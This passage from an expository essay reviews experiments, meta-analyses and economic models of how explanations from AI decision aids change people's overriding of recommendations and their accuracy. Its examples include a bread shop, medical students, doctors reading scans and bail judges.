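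The fourth experiment removed that guess and warned half of the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the price less if they saw the formula. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

This suggests that people missed the extra bathrooms more because the formula's numbers distracted them than because the formula convinced them. The apartment experiments are therefore good evidence that transparency can lower c, but weaker evidence that reasons persuade people to accept errors. A company could deal with distraction by flagging unusual cases, but a flag would do less for a doctor who has noticed the symptom and then read a convincing argument for ignoring it.

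The experiments also do not measure how much accuracy a company would lose, because the researchers chose the unusual apartments to expose the model's weakness. If such cases are rare, missing them has little effect on the share of correct decisions, though each mistake could be expensive.

### Why reasons sometimes reduce overriding and sometimes increase it

In the bread-shop experiment, seeing how an algorithm calculated its recommended order made people use the algorithm less, but the medical students and the screeners at MIT Solve moved towards the AI's answer when they saw its reasons. One likely cause of the difference is the kind of explanation. A calculation gives people steps they can repeat, criticise and try to improve. Generated text is an argument for the answer, and it rarely covers what the AI left out. The bread-shop results fit this distinction, because learning only why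 the algorithm recommended an order did not make people use it less.

The distinction doesn't fit the apartment experiments, where a visible formula reduced corrections. But the people in those experiments had little reason to prefer their own figure. In the bread shop, people had to enter their own order before they saw the algorithm's, and could defend it. Tapestry's allocators also had their own first judgement, based on experience. Having an earlier answer is not enough to protect people, though. The medical students recorded theirs and still gave up many correct ones. They often got the exam questions wrong, so they had good reason to doubt themselves.

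The effect of an explanation also depends on how hard it is to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation more when it is simpler than the task. In one earlier experiment, an AI answered questions about a passage of text, but checking its explanation took as much work as reading the passage, and people tended to accept its answer. A medical argument about blood fats may be similar, because a student who could find the flaw in it would probably have known the right drug already. By contrast, anyone can check a weighted average of three numbers.

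People can also resist a fluent explanation when it reveals something they object to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. They were more likely to overrule the AI when explanations showed that it had marked down borrowers for being women or not being white, even though following it would have earned more profit. Whether these overrides count as errors depends on whether the lender aims only to predict repayment or also to treat borrowers fairly.

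*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested how explanations of an AI's advice affected 85 doctors and medical students, who each looked at 80 chest X-rays with written explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Written explanations led to over-reliance on the AI. Explanations improved performance when correct advice came with accurate reasons and wrong advice with inaccurate ones. But when the AI was wrong and its explanation contained correct information, people were more likely to agree with the AI.

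This could happen at Tapestry if a language model wrote a paragraph to accompany the three-week average. An allocator who reads that recent sales have been steady and that eight bags will cover normal demand may accept the recommendation and forget about the street festival. The shop would then run out, even if both statements were true.

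## The view that explanations add little to the recommendation itself

The allocator who read a reassuring paragraph and forgot the street festival might have sent eight bags even without the explanation, because the program recommended eight. Some researchers think this is typical. In their view, most of the accuracy that people gain from an AI comes from the recommendation itself, as do most of the mistakes it leads them into, and adding reasons changes the average result very little.

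An experiment can test this view only if some participants see the recommendation without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group, and Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) list its results for two tasks in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. When people predicted a stranger's income bracket, they were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 73% with the prediction and the rule behind it. Comparing only the first and last groups would be misleading, because six of the nine points of improvement came from the prediction alone and the other three could be due to chance. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the prediction made almost no difference (63.7% alone, 63.9% with it), and accuracy with the rule was 60%.

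Wrong recommendations can also harm decisions when they come without explanations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

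### What the pooled experiments show

Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* is a meta-analysis, which means it combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. It covers 33 studies from 27 papers. Participants chose between set answers in tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or deciding whether a mushroom was edible. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag expressed each result as a *standardised mean difference*, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group differ. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

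In a comparison of 4,589 participants, those with explained AI did better than those with no support by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Comparing explained with unexplained AI isolates the effect of the explanations. Across 7,706 participants, that difference was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16).

In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues list, the standard deviation of accuracy was mostly between 5 and 15 percentage points. If it is 10, explained AI raises accuracy by about five points over no support (0.52 standard deviations), and adding the explanation to a bare recommendation raises it by a little under one point (0.09). The explanation would then prevent about nine errors in 1,000 decisions, which a bank might welcome if its staff could read the explanations quickly. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 does not give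 the recommendation's exact contribution.

The results varied a great deal between studies. Haag estimates that 86% of the variation in the comparison with no support, and 50% in the comparison with unexplained AI, reflects more than sampling error. Removing five unusual results from the 68 estimates in the second comparison cut that figure to 15%, though dropping extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. The pooled effect was almost unchanged, at 0.10, so the small average doesn't depend on those five. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which inputs mattered, gave similar past examples or described what would have changed the answer.

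Explanations helped less in better-run studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants dropped after assignment and selective reporting. Explanations improved on unexplained AI by 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the four high-risk studies, out of 33, the pooled effect drops to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The comparison with no support did not show this pattern, so the evidence that AI recommendations help is stronger than the evidence that explanations add to them.

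The estimate has changed little as evidence has accumulated. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues had only nine articles, with 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained AI. They found a difference of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which was compatible with both modest harm and a useful gain. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 analysis, found 0.09 from 16 studies, with an interval that just included zero. The three estimates are not independent, because the later analyses reuse many of the same experiments. Definitions of an explanation also differ, since Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as one, while Haag allowed confidence scores in the unexplained condition.

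Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached a similar result from a larger set of 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 when the AI gave explanations and by 0.65 when it did not. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it mostly compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not, and the two groups may have used different kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide work between people and AI.

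This evidence doesn't settle whether a company should choose an interpretable model. Most of the studies in Haag's analysis added explanations to an opaque model, so they provide little evidence about models simple enough for people to follow. The analysis also leaves out decisions about quantities, such as how many bags to send.

### Revealing the prediction before the explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, followed the same people as they received each piece of help, whereas most experiments compare different groups. The 27 participants, all master's students, worked out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image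 that had influenced the AI.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by nearly 13 points and left their confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

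The design separates the two effects well, but it may understate what explanations can do. Participants had already decided whether to accept the AI's answer when they saw the explanation, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The sample was also too small to rule out a gain of a few points.

Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities for each option to the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy.

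Their third experiment is evidence against the view that explanations add little. Eighty students answered logic questions from a law school admission test, again after seeing an AI's answer. Accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone, 47.0% with probabilities, 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 72.5% with explanations by ChatGPT-5. Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers than students who saw the answer alone (89.2% vs. 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% vs. 27.5%).

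Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The content of the explanations may also matter. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, so students could have found a good case for the right answer even when the AI recommended another. Each group had only 20 students, and Bansal and colleagues (2021) found no significant gain from explanations on questions from the same test. Still, an average gain of one point could come from a few explanations that help a great deal.

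### Opposite effects that cancel out

The meta-analyses pool overall accuracy, so a gain when the AI is right can offset a loss when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept ten more of every 100 recommendations, whether or not they are correct. In a two-option task, this raises accuracy by ten points when the AI is right and lowers it by ten when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, these changes cancel out and the explanation appears to have no effect. If the AI is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by two points, and at 90% it rises by eight. An explanation that made people reject ten more of every 100 would lower accuracy by the same amounts.

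Some of the pooled experiments show signs of such cancelling. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the explanations in Bansal's experiment made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues on spotting abusive comments online, accuracy was about 52% with or without explanations, but people who saw explanations tended to miss more abusive comments and flag fewer harmless ones. That change would matter to a website that considers one of these errors much worse than the other. The effects on the medical students described earlier were also opposite for right and wrong advice, and only partly cancelled.

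Effects can also cancel out across experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which a new study's true effect would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation is 10, this is a range from roughly six points of harm to seven points of benefit. A company that expects its explanations to have the average effect could be badly wrong. The conditions of use may explain some of this spread, and researchers have since reanalysed pooled data by whether participants received outcome feedback.

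### Experiments with too much wrong advice

Researchers have a practical reason to show people more AI errors than they would see at work. If an AI is right 97% of the time, someone who answers ten questions will probably see no wrong advice, and researchers will not learn how people respond to it. Many experiments therefore use difficult cases or deliberately select the AI's mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), one AI was right 71% of the time and another 64%. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the studies they reviewed simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide how often it errs and on which cases.

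Cohen and colleagues chose the items in their second and third experiments so that exactly 40% of the AI's answers were wrong. One of the models they used for the visual puzzles was right on 87.9% of its test data, so students saw errors at more than three times that model's normal rate. In the staged experiment, the screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, but the published percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 decisions analysed. Believing the displayed figure would have led participants to trust the AI too much.

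The logic questions show how much the effect of support depends on how often the AI is wrong. Based on the students' responses to right and wrong answers, the table shows how each kind of support would change accuracy, compared with the AI's answer alone, if the AI were wrong less often.

| Support added to the AI's answer | AI wrong 40% of the time (as tested) | AI wrong 20% | AI wrong 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
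| Probabilities | −1.5 points | −4.5 points | −6.0 points |
| Expert explanations | +7.0 points | +6.4 points | +6.1 points |
| ChatGPT-5 explanations | +24.0 points | +25.4 points | +26.0 points |

Probabilities appear almost harmless in the experiment because they made students more sceptical of every AI answer, right or wrong. Students accepted 7.5 percentage points fewer of the correct answers and corrected 7.5 points more of the wrong ones. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by six points. The benefit of the two kinds of written explanation depends less on how often the AI is wrong, because they helped students with both right and wrong answers.

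How often the AI is wrong also affects whether people appear to outperform it. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right only 85% of the time, so their overrides would lower accuracy overall.

These calculations assume that the AI's error rate does not affect how people respond to its right and wrong advice. People who rarely saw it fail would probably trust it more, especially if they learned the right answer after each decision. Real use may also be harder than an experiment, because staff may consult an AI mainly about hard cases and a model may do worse on new cases than on its test data. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the set-ups researchers choose to study may not represent how people use AI in practice.

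Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect of explanations, because most studies did not report the necessary figures or were too similar. The pooled effect of 0.09 is therefore an average over whatever AI error rates the researchers used. A hospital whose AI is right 95% of the time would need separate estimates of how explanations affect its doctors' responses to right and wrong advice, weighted 19 to 1.

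## Whether a careful user always gains from seeing the reasons

More information can never make an ideal user's decisions worse. A doctor who sees a recommendation and the reasons for it has all the information that a doctor with a black box has, and can ignore the reasons. If all doctors were ideal users, a hospital would not need to measure how they respond to explanations. When an explanation lowers accuracy, the users must differ from the ideal in some way, and the remedy depends on how they differ.

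### Blackwell's argument

The statistician David Blackwell made this argument precise in the early 1950s. One source of information is *more informative* than another if someone with the first could produce the second from it by leaving out details or adding random noise. Blackwell proved that, for any decision, people who revise their beliefs correctly and choose the best action never do worse on average with the more informative source. Someone who knows an algorithm's inputs and how it weighed each one could work out its recommendation, so the reasons are more informative than the recommendation alone.

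Suppose an algorithm is right on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer who sees no reasons does best by accepting every recommendation. The reasons show that ten recommendations rest on an old income figure, and the officer knows that only four in ten such recommendations are right. Overruling those ten corrects six errors and introduces four, so accuracy rises to 82%. If seven of the ten had been right, the officer would have accepted all ten and accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

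The officer could not have avoided the four harmful overrides, because nothing distinguished those applications from the other six. Blackwell's guarantee applies to the average, so a careful user may still overrule some good advice after reading the reasons. The guarantee has four premises:

- The recommendations stay the same, and only what the user sees about them changes.
- The user knows how reliable the reasons are and revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. A misleading explanation does no harm on average to someone who knows how often such explanations mislead.
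- The user wants only to be right, and weighs different errors as the organisation does.
- Reading and checking the reasons costs the user nothing.

Tapestry's comparison does not meet the first premise because the company replaced one model with another. Blackwell's theorem therefore does not rule out Tapestry's result, even for perfectly careful allocators.

### When the user misjudges the evidence

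Few people revise probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) examines what happens to the guarantee when they don't, using examples that are easy to adapt to a shop. Stocking a new design earns $2,000 if it sells and loses $3,000 if it doesn't, so it is worth stocking only if the chance that it sells is above 60%. Before consulting a program, the shop's buyer puts that chance at 50%.

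Overreacting to a signal can be worse than having no signal. Suppose a favourable signal should raise the buyer's estimate of the chance to 56%, which is still too low to justify stocking the design, but the buyer raises it to 62.5% and stocks the design. The shop then loses about $190 on average each time, whereas it would have lost nothing without the signal. The persuasiveness weight in the model of the medical students describes this kind of mistake.

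Underreaction does less damage, but it can still make seeing the reasons worse than seeing only a recommendation. Suppose a black box recommends two out of three designs, and 75% of the designs it recommends sell, while those it doesn't recommend never sell. A buyer who moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence justifies treats a 75% chance of selling as 62.5%, and still stocks the recommended designs. The shop earns an average of $500 for each design the buyer considers.

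Now the program gives its reasons, which show that half the recommended designs have an 87.5% chance of selling and the other half have a 62.5% chance. The same buyer treats 62.5% as 56% and turns down the weaker half. Each rejected design would have earned $125 on average, so the shop's average falls to $458. The buyer still does better with the reasons than with no information, but worse than with the recommendation alone.

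Whitmeyer also studies rules for updating beliefs in which any distortion of the correct probability is the same whatever its source, including undistorted ones. Bayes' rule is provably the only one of these under which extra information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision. Nearly every consistent mistake therefore makes more information harmful in some decision. The proof does not show that such decisions are common, and a user with a slight bias may never face one.

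Before reading an explanation, people may also misjudge how useful it would be. In a secondary experiment by Chan, participants received private information that made an explanation more useful, yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. After a brief tutorial, that amount rose by 23.7%. Training can therefore probably correct this mistake, at least in the short term.

### Two reasons for disagreeing with an algorithm

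Even a user who reasons perfectly may be more likely to follow an algorithm when they can't see its reasons. Li and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this can happen, and the model is easiest to understand with a diagnosis as the example.

A scan may show two features, say a dark spot and a cluster of white dots. One of them is critical, meaning that it is present exactly when the patient has the disease. The other is noise and appears by chance. Nobody knows for certain which is which. The doctor and the program each have two skills:

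- *Attention skill* is the probability of noticing a feature that is present. Neither the doctor nor the program ever sees a feature that is absent.
- *Comprehension skill* is the probability of correctly judging which feature is critical.

The doctor examines the scan first and makes a diagnosis. The program analyzes it independently and makes a recommendation. The doctor then sees the recommendation and, if the program is interpretable rather than a black box, also sees which features it detected and which one it treated as critical. Finally, the doctor revises the probability of disease by Bayes' rule and chooses the more likely diagnosis. Li and colleagues set the probabilities so that the doctor and the program each initially diagnose disease only when they detect the feature they treat as critical.

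Suppose the doctor considers the spot critical, sees the dots but no spot, and concludes that the patient is healthy, but the program recommends a diagnosis of disease. The disagreement is an *attention difference* if the program detected a faint spot that the doctor missed. It is a *comprehension difference* if the program also found no spot but treats the dots as critical.

An attention difference always persuades a careful doctor, because in this model nobody sees a spot that isn't there. A comprehension difference gives the doctor no new fact about the scan, only a competing judgement about which feature matters. The doctor should give way only if their own comprehension skill is at or below a threshold, which Li and colleagues call p_I. With simpler symbols than theirs, the formula is

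p_I = k(N + m) / [(1 − k)D + kN + (2k − 1)m].

Here k is the program's comprehension skill, N is the odds against the noise feature being present, D is the odds against disease, and m is the chance that the doctor and the program would both miss a feature that is present.

For one of their charts, Li and colleagues assume that 24.7% of patients have the disease and that the noise feature appears in 23%. The doctor detects 81.9% of the features present and the program detects 91.6%. The program correctly identifies the critical feature 77.5% of the time. These values give N = 0.77/0.23 = 3.348, D = 0.753/0.247 = 3.049, and m = 0.181 × 0.084 = 0.015. The threshold is 2.606/3.289, or about 0.79.

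In a comprehension difference, a doctor whose comprehension skill is above 0.79 should keep the original diagnosis, and a doctor below that threshold should accept the program's. The threshold is slightly higher than the program's skill of 0.775, mainly because the disease is a little more common than the noise feature. An observed feature is therefore slightly more likely to be the critical one, which favours the program's diagnosis of disease.

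### Why hiding the reasons persuades, and what it costs

A doctor with a black box can't tell which kind of disagreement it is, and has to average over both. The table applies the model's formulas to 100 cases in which the program disagrees with a doctor who has a comprehension skill of 0.82, has seen the dots but no spot, and has diagnosed no disease.

| Kind of disagreement | Cases | Patients with the disease | Right diagnoses with reasons | Right diagnoses without reasons |
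|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention difference | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Comprehension difference | 85 | 39 | 46 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 61 | 54 |

With the reasons, the doctor accepts the 15 recommendations based on a missed spot and rejects the other 85. Without the reasons, the doctor knows only that 54% of such patients have the disease, and accepts all 100 recommendations. Li and colleagues call this the *averaging effect*, because the 15 certain cases make the 85 doubtful ones look acceptable.

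The black box is much more persuasive here, but the doctor makes seven more mistakes per 100 disagreements.

With the values above, every doctor whose comprehension skill is at or below about 0.85 always follows a black box. Doctors between 0.79 and 0.85, however, resist the interpretable program when the disagreement is about comprehension. Less attentive doctors have more reason to suspect that they missed something, so if doctors noticed only 60% of features, this range would extend from 0.79 to about 0.91. With the original attention skill, doctors above about 0.94 follow the interpretable program more often than the black box. They are good enough to discount an unexplained recommendation, but still accept evidence of a spot they missed.

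Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer than for breast imaging. They argue that a lung diagnosis depends mostly on spotting a nodule, while a breast diagnosis depends more on interpreting what is visible. This fits the model, though the programs and the radiologists may have differed in other ways.

Hiding the reasons can also reduce accuracy when the doctor and the program reach the same diagnosis. Suppose the doctor still considers the spot critical, but sees neither feature. The program detects a faint spot but treats the dots as critical, finds none, and recommends diagnosing no disease. A doctor with a skill of 0.82 who learns about the spot should raise the chance of disease to about 59% and reverse the diagnosis. If the program were a black box, the same doctor would see only that its diagnosis matched their own, and would put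 the chance below 2%.

Li and colleagues prove that the reasons raise accuracy in such cases if the doctor's comprehension skill is high enough (here, above about 0.76). Studies that examine only disagreements would miss this benefit. Guo and colleagues' framework, for example, excludes cases of agreement.

### Users who want to look competent

So far the doctor has wanted only the right diagnosis, and hiding the program's reasons has never helped. Li and colleagues then assume that the doctor cares about appearing competent, which economists call a *career concern*. Some doctors are experts who always know which feature is critical, while the others judge this less accurately than the program does. A supervisor sees what the doctor noticed, the first and final diagnoses, and whatever the program reveals. Each doctor tries to convince the supervisor that they are an expert.

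When an interpretable program disagrees with a doctor about which feature is critical, an expert is right to keep their original diagnosis. A less skilled doctor would be right more often by accepting the program's diagnosis, but they reject it to protect their reputation, because accepting it would reveal that they are not an expert.

With a black box, the supervisor can't see why the program disagreed with the doctor. If the program is good enough, even an expert accepts its recommendation, because the expert may have missed a feature. Less skilled doctors can then accept it too without revealing their lack of expertise, and they benefit from the program's better comprehension. The supervisor isn't misled about anyone's ability, but doesn't learn which doctors are experts.

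Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons raises average accuracy if the share of experts is small enough. An invented example that meets all their assumptions shows how the share matters. Suppose 25% of patients have the disease and the noise feature appears in 20%. Doctors notice 30% of the features present and the program notices 50%. The program judges which feature is critical correctly 80% of the time, and the less skilled doctors do so 72% of the time. Hiding the reasons then raises the less skilled doctors' accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and lowers the experts' by 2.9. The hospital gains overall only if fewer than about 31% of its doctors are experts. (The published proof uses a more cautious bound, which in this example would guarantee a gain only below about 1.3%.)

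The motive is realistic. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, people often regard doctors who use computerised decision aids as less capable, and people use AI less when their reliance on it is more visible. Some laws also make it harder to consult AI discreetly. Texas, for example, requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

Li and colleagues suggest that career concerns might explain why Tapestry's staff did better with the less interpretable model. But their result depends on several conditions that an employer would have to check.

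The experts must also find the unexplained recommendation persuasive. With the values in the earlier chart, a perfect expert would always follow the black box only if its comprehension skill were above 94%. It is only 77.5%. If experts reject the recommendation, accepting it reveals a lack of skill, as before. Li and colleagues note that the black box could be less persuasive if even the best doctors were imperfect.

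Hiding the reasons may also fail to raise accuracy if less skilled users can't imitate the experts. This can happen when a hospital audits diagnoses or requires doctors to document their reasoning, because experts can then show that they were right to resist the program. Telling the supervisor the right diagnosis afterwards also gives doctors less reason to stick to a probable mistake. In the model, telling the supervisor never lowers accuracy when the program is interpretable, but hiding the reasons can still work better if doctors care about almost nothing except their reputation.

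The direction of the persuasion effect depends on which errors people make when they look at the evidence. Li and colleagues assume that people miss features but never imagine them. If they instead assume that people notice every feature but sometimes see one that isn't there, a black box becomes less persuasive. A doctor who found no spot would then know that a program reporting one had made a mistake. Circuit board inspection may sometimes be closer to this case, if an AI flags specks of dust that an inspector can see are harmless.

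A less drastic remedy would be to let doctors consult the program in private, so that the supervisor sees only the final diagnosis. Li and colleagues prove that this raises accuracy with an interpretable program in the special case where the disease and the noise feature are equally common. Privacy removes the doctors' reason for rejecting good advice, and they still learn about the spots they missed.

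### When checking takes effort

The remaining premise, that attention takes no effort, is false in almost every workplace. *Beyond the Black Box* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt) models a user who reasons correctly but has to decide how much effort to put into each case.

In the model, the program is either sound, in which case its prediction is always right, or unreliable, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. An explanation indicates which of these applies, with a reliability from 50% (useless) to 100% (perfect). The user combines the prediction and the explanation by Bayes' rule, and can then study the case as well. Studying costs more the more uncertainty it removes. If attention costs t per unit, measured against a value of 1 for a right decision, a user who studies a case does so until they are right with probability

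e^(1/t) / (1 + e^(1/t)).

If they are already surer than this, they don't study the case at all.

Suppose t is 0.5, the program has an even chance of being sound, and the user initially considers both answers equally likely. The program is then right 75% of the time, and the formula gives 7.39/8.39, or 88%. The table shows what follows from the equations Boyacı and colleagues derive, with h and c defined as before.

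| | No explanation | Perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations overruled (h) | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected (c) | 61% | 88% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of all decisions | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 94.0% |

The explanation reduces over-reliance because it shows the user when the program is guessing. The user then ignores the prediction, studies the case independently, and catches most of the wrong guesses. The user also sometimes rejects a correct guess, so under-reliance rises, but by much less than over-reliance falls. When the explanation shows that the program is sound, the user accepts its prediction at once and is always right.

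Weak explanations, which in this example are those with a reliability below about 76%, don't change accuracy. Users who read one begin with a better idea of the answer but still study the case until they are 88% sure, so the explanation only saves them effort. A fluent paragraph that sounds equally good for right and wrong predictions has a reliability of 50%, and a careful user would ignore it.

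A strong explanation can reduce or increase the user's effort. At t = 0.5, a perfect explanation reduces average effort by about 17%. At t = 0.8, where attention is harder to give, it raises average effort to about two and a half times the black-box level, and accuracy rises from 78% to 89%. With the black box, the recommendation was right 75% of the time and this user studied each case only slightly. The explanation shows that half of the recommendations are guesses, and those cases now need closer study. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, this extra burden arises when explanations are most needed, which is when the user is short of time, the task is complex and the program's quality is in doubt.

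A hospital might therefore find that explanations make its doctors slower but more accurate. It might lose some of the benefit if it gave them no extra time, although the model already includes users who take less care to save effort.

Boyacı and colleagues relax several of their assumptions. If a more explainable program is less accurate, the gain shrinks. In the example with t = 0.5, suppose the sound version of an explainable program is wrong 10% of the time. A perfect explanation then raises accuracy only from about 88% to about 89%. If explanations are too hard to read, users ignore them, and accuracy stays the same as with the black box.

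The second extension fits an experiment in which people used an AI's help to find the exit from a maze. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that some earlier explanations had no effect partly because they didn't make checking the AI's answer easy enough. Boyacı and colleagues illustrate this with the same task, in which a path to the exit is easy to check if it is highlighted but not if it is written as a list of about 25 turns.

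The model's main weakness is its prediction that a black box's unexplained recommendation saves the user effort but doesn't improve accuracy. In the first example, the user is right 88% of the time with or without the recommendation. But in many experiments, the recommendation itself produced most of the gain in accuracy. The main model predicts no gain because it covers only cases where the recommendation alone never convinces the user to stop checking. Many real users accept a recommendation without checking, or can't reach 88% however long they look.

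### Costly attention can still lower accuracy

Boyacı and colleagues find no loss of accuracy from explanations, but this may be because their user has only two answers to choose from. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) considers a teacher who wants a student to learn as much as possible, and a student who pays attention only as far as it seems worth the effort. The teacher should always provide full information when there are two possible answers, because all of it helps the student tell them apart. With three, the student may spend effort on a less important distinction, so the teacher does better to leave something out when paying attention takes moderate effort.

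A diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, so a doctor given a long explanation might spend time telling two rare conditions apart and neglect the common one. This would be a sensible use of time for the doctor, who weighs accuracy against effort, but a hospital that cares only about accuracy would get less accurate diagnoses.

Li and colleagues give another example, in which the user can pay for a second look at the evidence. An interpretable program shows its user which feature it considers critical, and this may be enough to make a second look seem not worthwhile. With a black box, the user is more likely to look again and, in the example, is right more often. However, they work this out for a program that never notices any feature, and say that it extends only to programs that rarely do, which would be of little use in a hospital.

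### Which premise has to fail

If the algorithm and its recommendations stay the same, showing the reasons can lower average accuracy only if users misjudge how informative the reasons are, want something besides accuracy, or limit how much attention they give. Evidence that users sometimes made mistakes after reading an explanation does not show that any of these happened. Explanations made the medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong but more accurate on average, which is compatible with careful use.

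Participants in the bread-shop experiment worked online, and no supervisor watched them defer to the algorithm, so career concerns are unlikely to explain why those who saw the calculation used the algorithm less. If this cost them money, the most likely cause is the overconfidence that Altintas and colleagues propose. At Tapestry, where allocators had colleagues and managers, either career concerns or overconfidence could have contributed.

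An employer that finds a loss from showing the program's reasons should identify the cause before hiding them. Allocators who reject good advice to protect their reputation might accept it if they could consult the program privately. Allocators who think they can improve on the three-week average would probably still overrule the program in private, and would need to learn how often they were wrong before they accepted its advice.

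## Whether people who overrule know something the algorithm does not

An allocator who overrules the three-week average because of a street festival may have a good reason, since the average doesn't account for the festival. If staff often have information like this and use it well, showing them how a program works helps them see what it has missed. If they have none, and the program makes good use of its own inputs, extra overrides will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. Much of the dispute about interpretability therefore depends on what the people who overrule programs know.

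People who overrule an algorithm also have to recognise when their information matters. In the earlier loan example, staff knew something useful and corrected 30% of the algorithm's errors, but they also overruled 10% of its correct recommendations. The lender would have done better without their overrides.

People in some jobs have useful information that the algorithm lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information that the AI lacked improved professional radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions did not on average. It is harder to establish how well people use such information when they overrule an algorithm at work. Most field studies of this question do not vary how much of the algorithm staff can see, so they provide evidence about overrides in general and only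 indirect evidence about interpretability.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most careful of the earlier field studies. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A points system turned facts such as age and previous convictions into risk scores, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

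A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because they want to release more people, which reflects a difference in values, not skill. To remove the effect of this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what share of released defendants would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

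The records don't directly show whether judges did better than the algorithm, because some defendants it would have released were detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, since judges did not choose at random whom to detain. Testing the extreme assumptions, that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, shows only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is somewhere between 0% and 98%.

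Angelova and colleagues got round the problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released everyone with a low score, the misconduct rate among that judge's low-scoring defendants would be the algorithm's rate for releasing that group. Few judges were quite so lenient, but many came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line ended at a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this for other score cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

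The straight-line estimate could be wrong if the true relationship is curved. Angelova and colleagues therefore also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge in each group and calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for the few remaining defendants, which hardly changed the conclusion.

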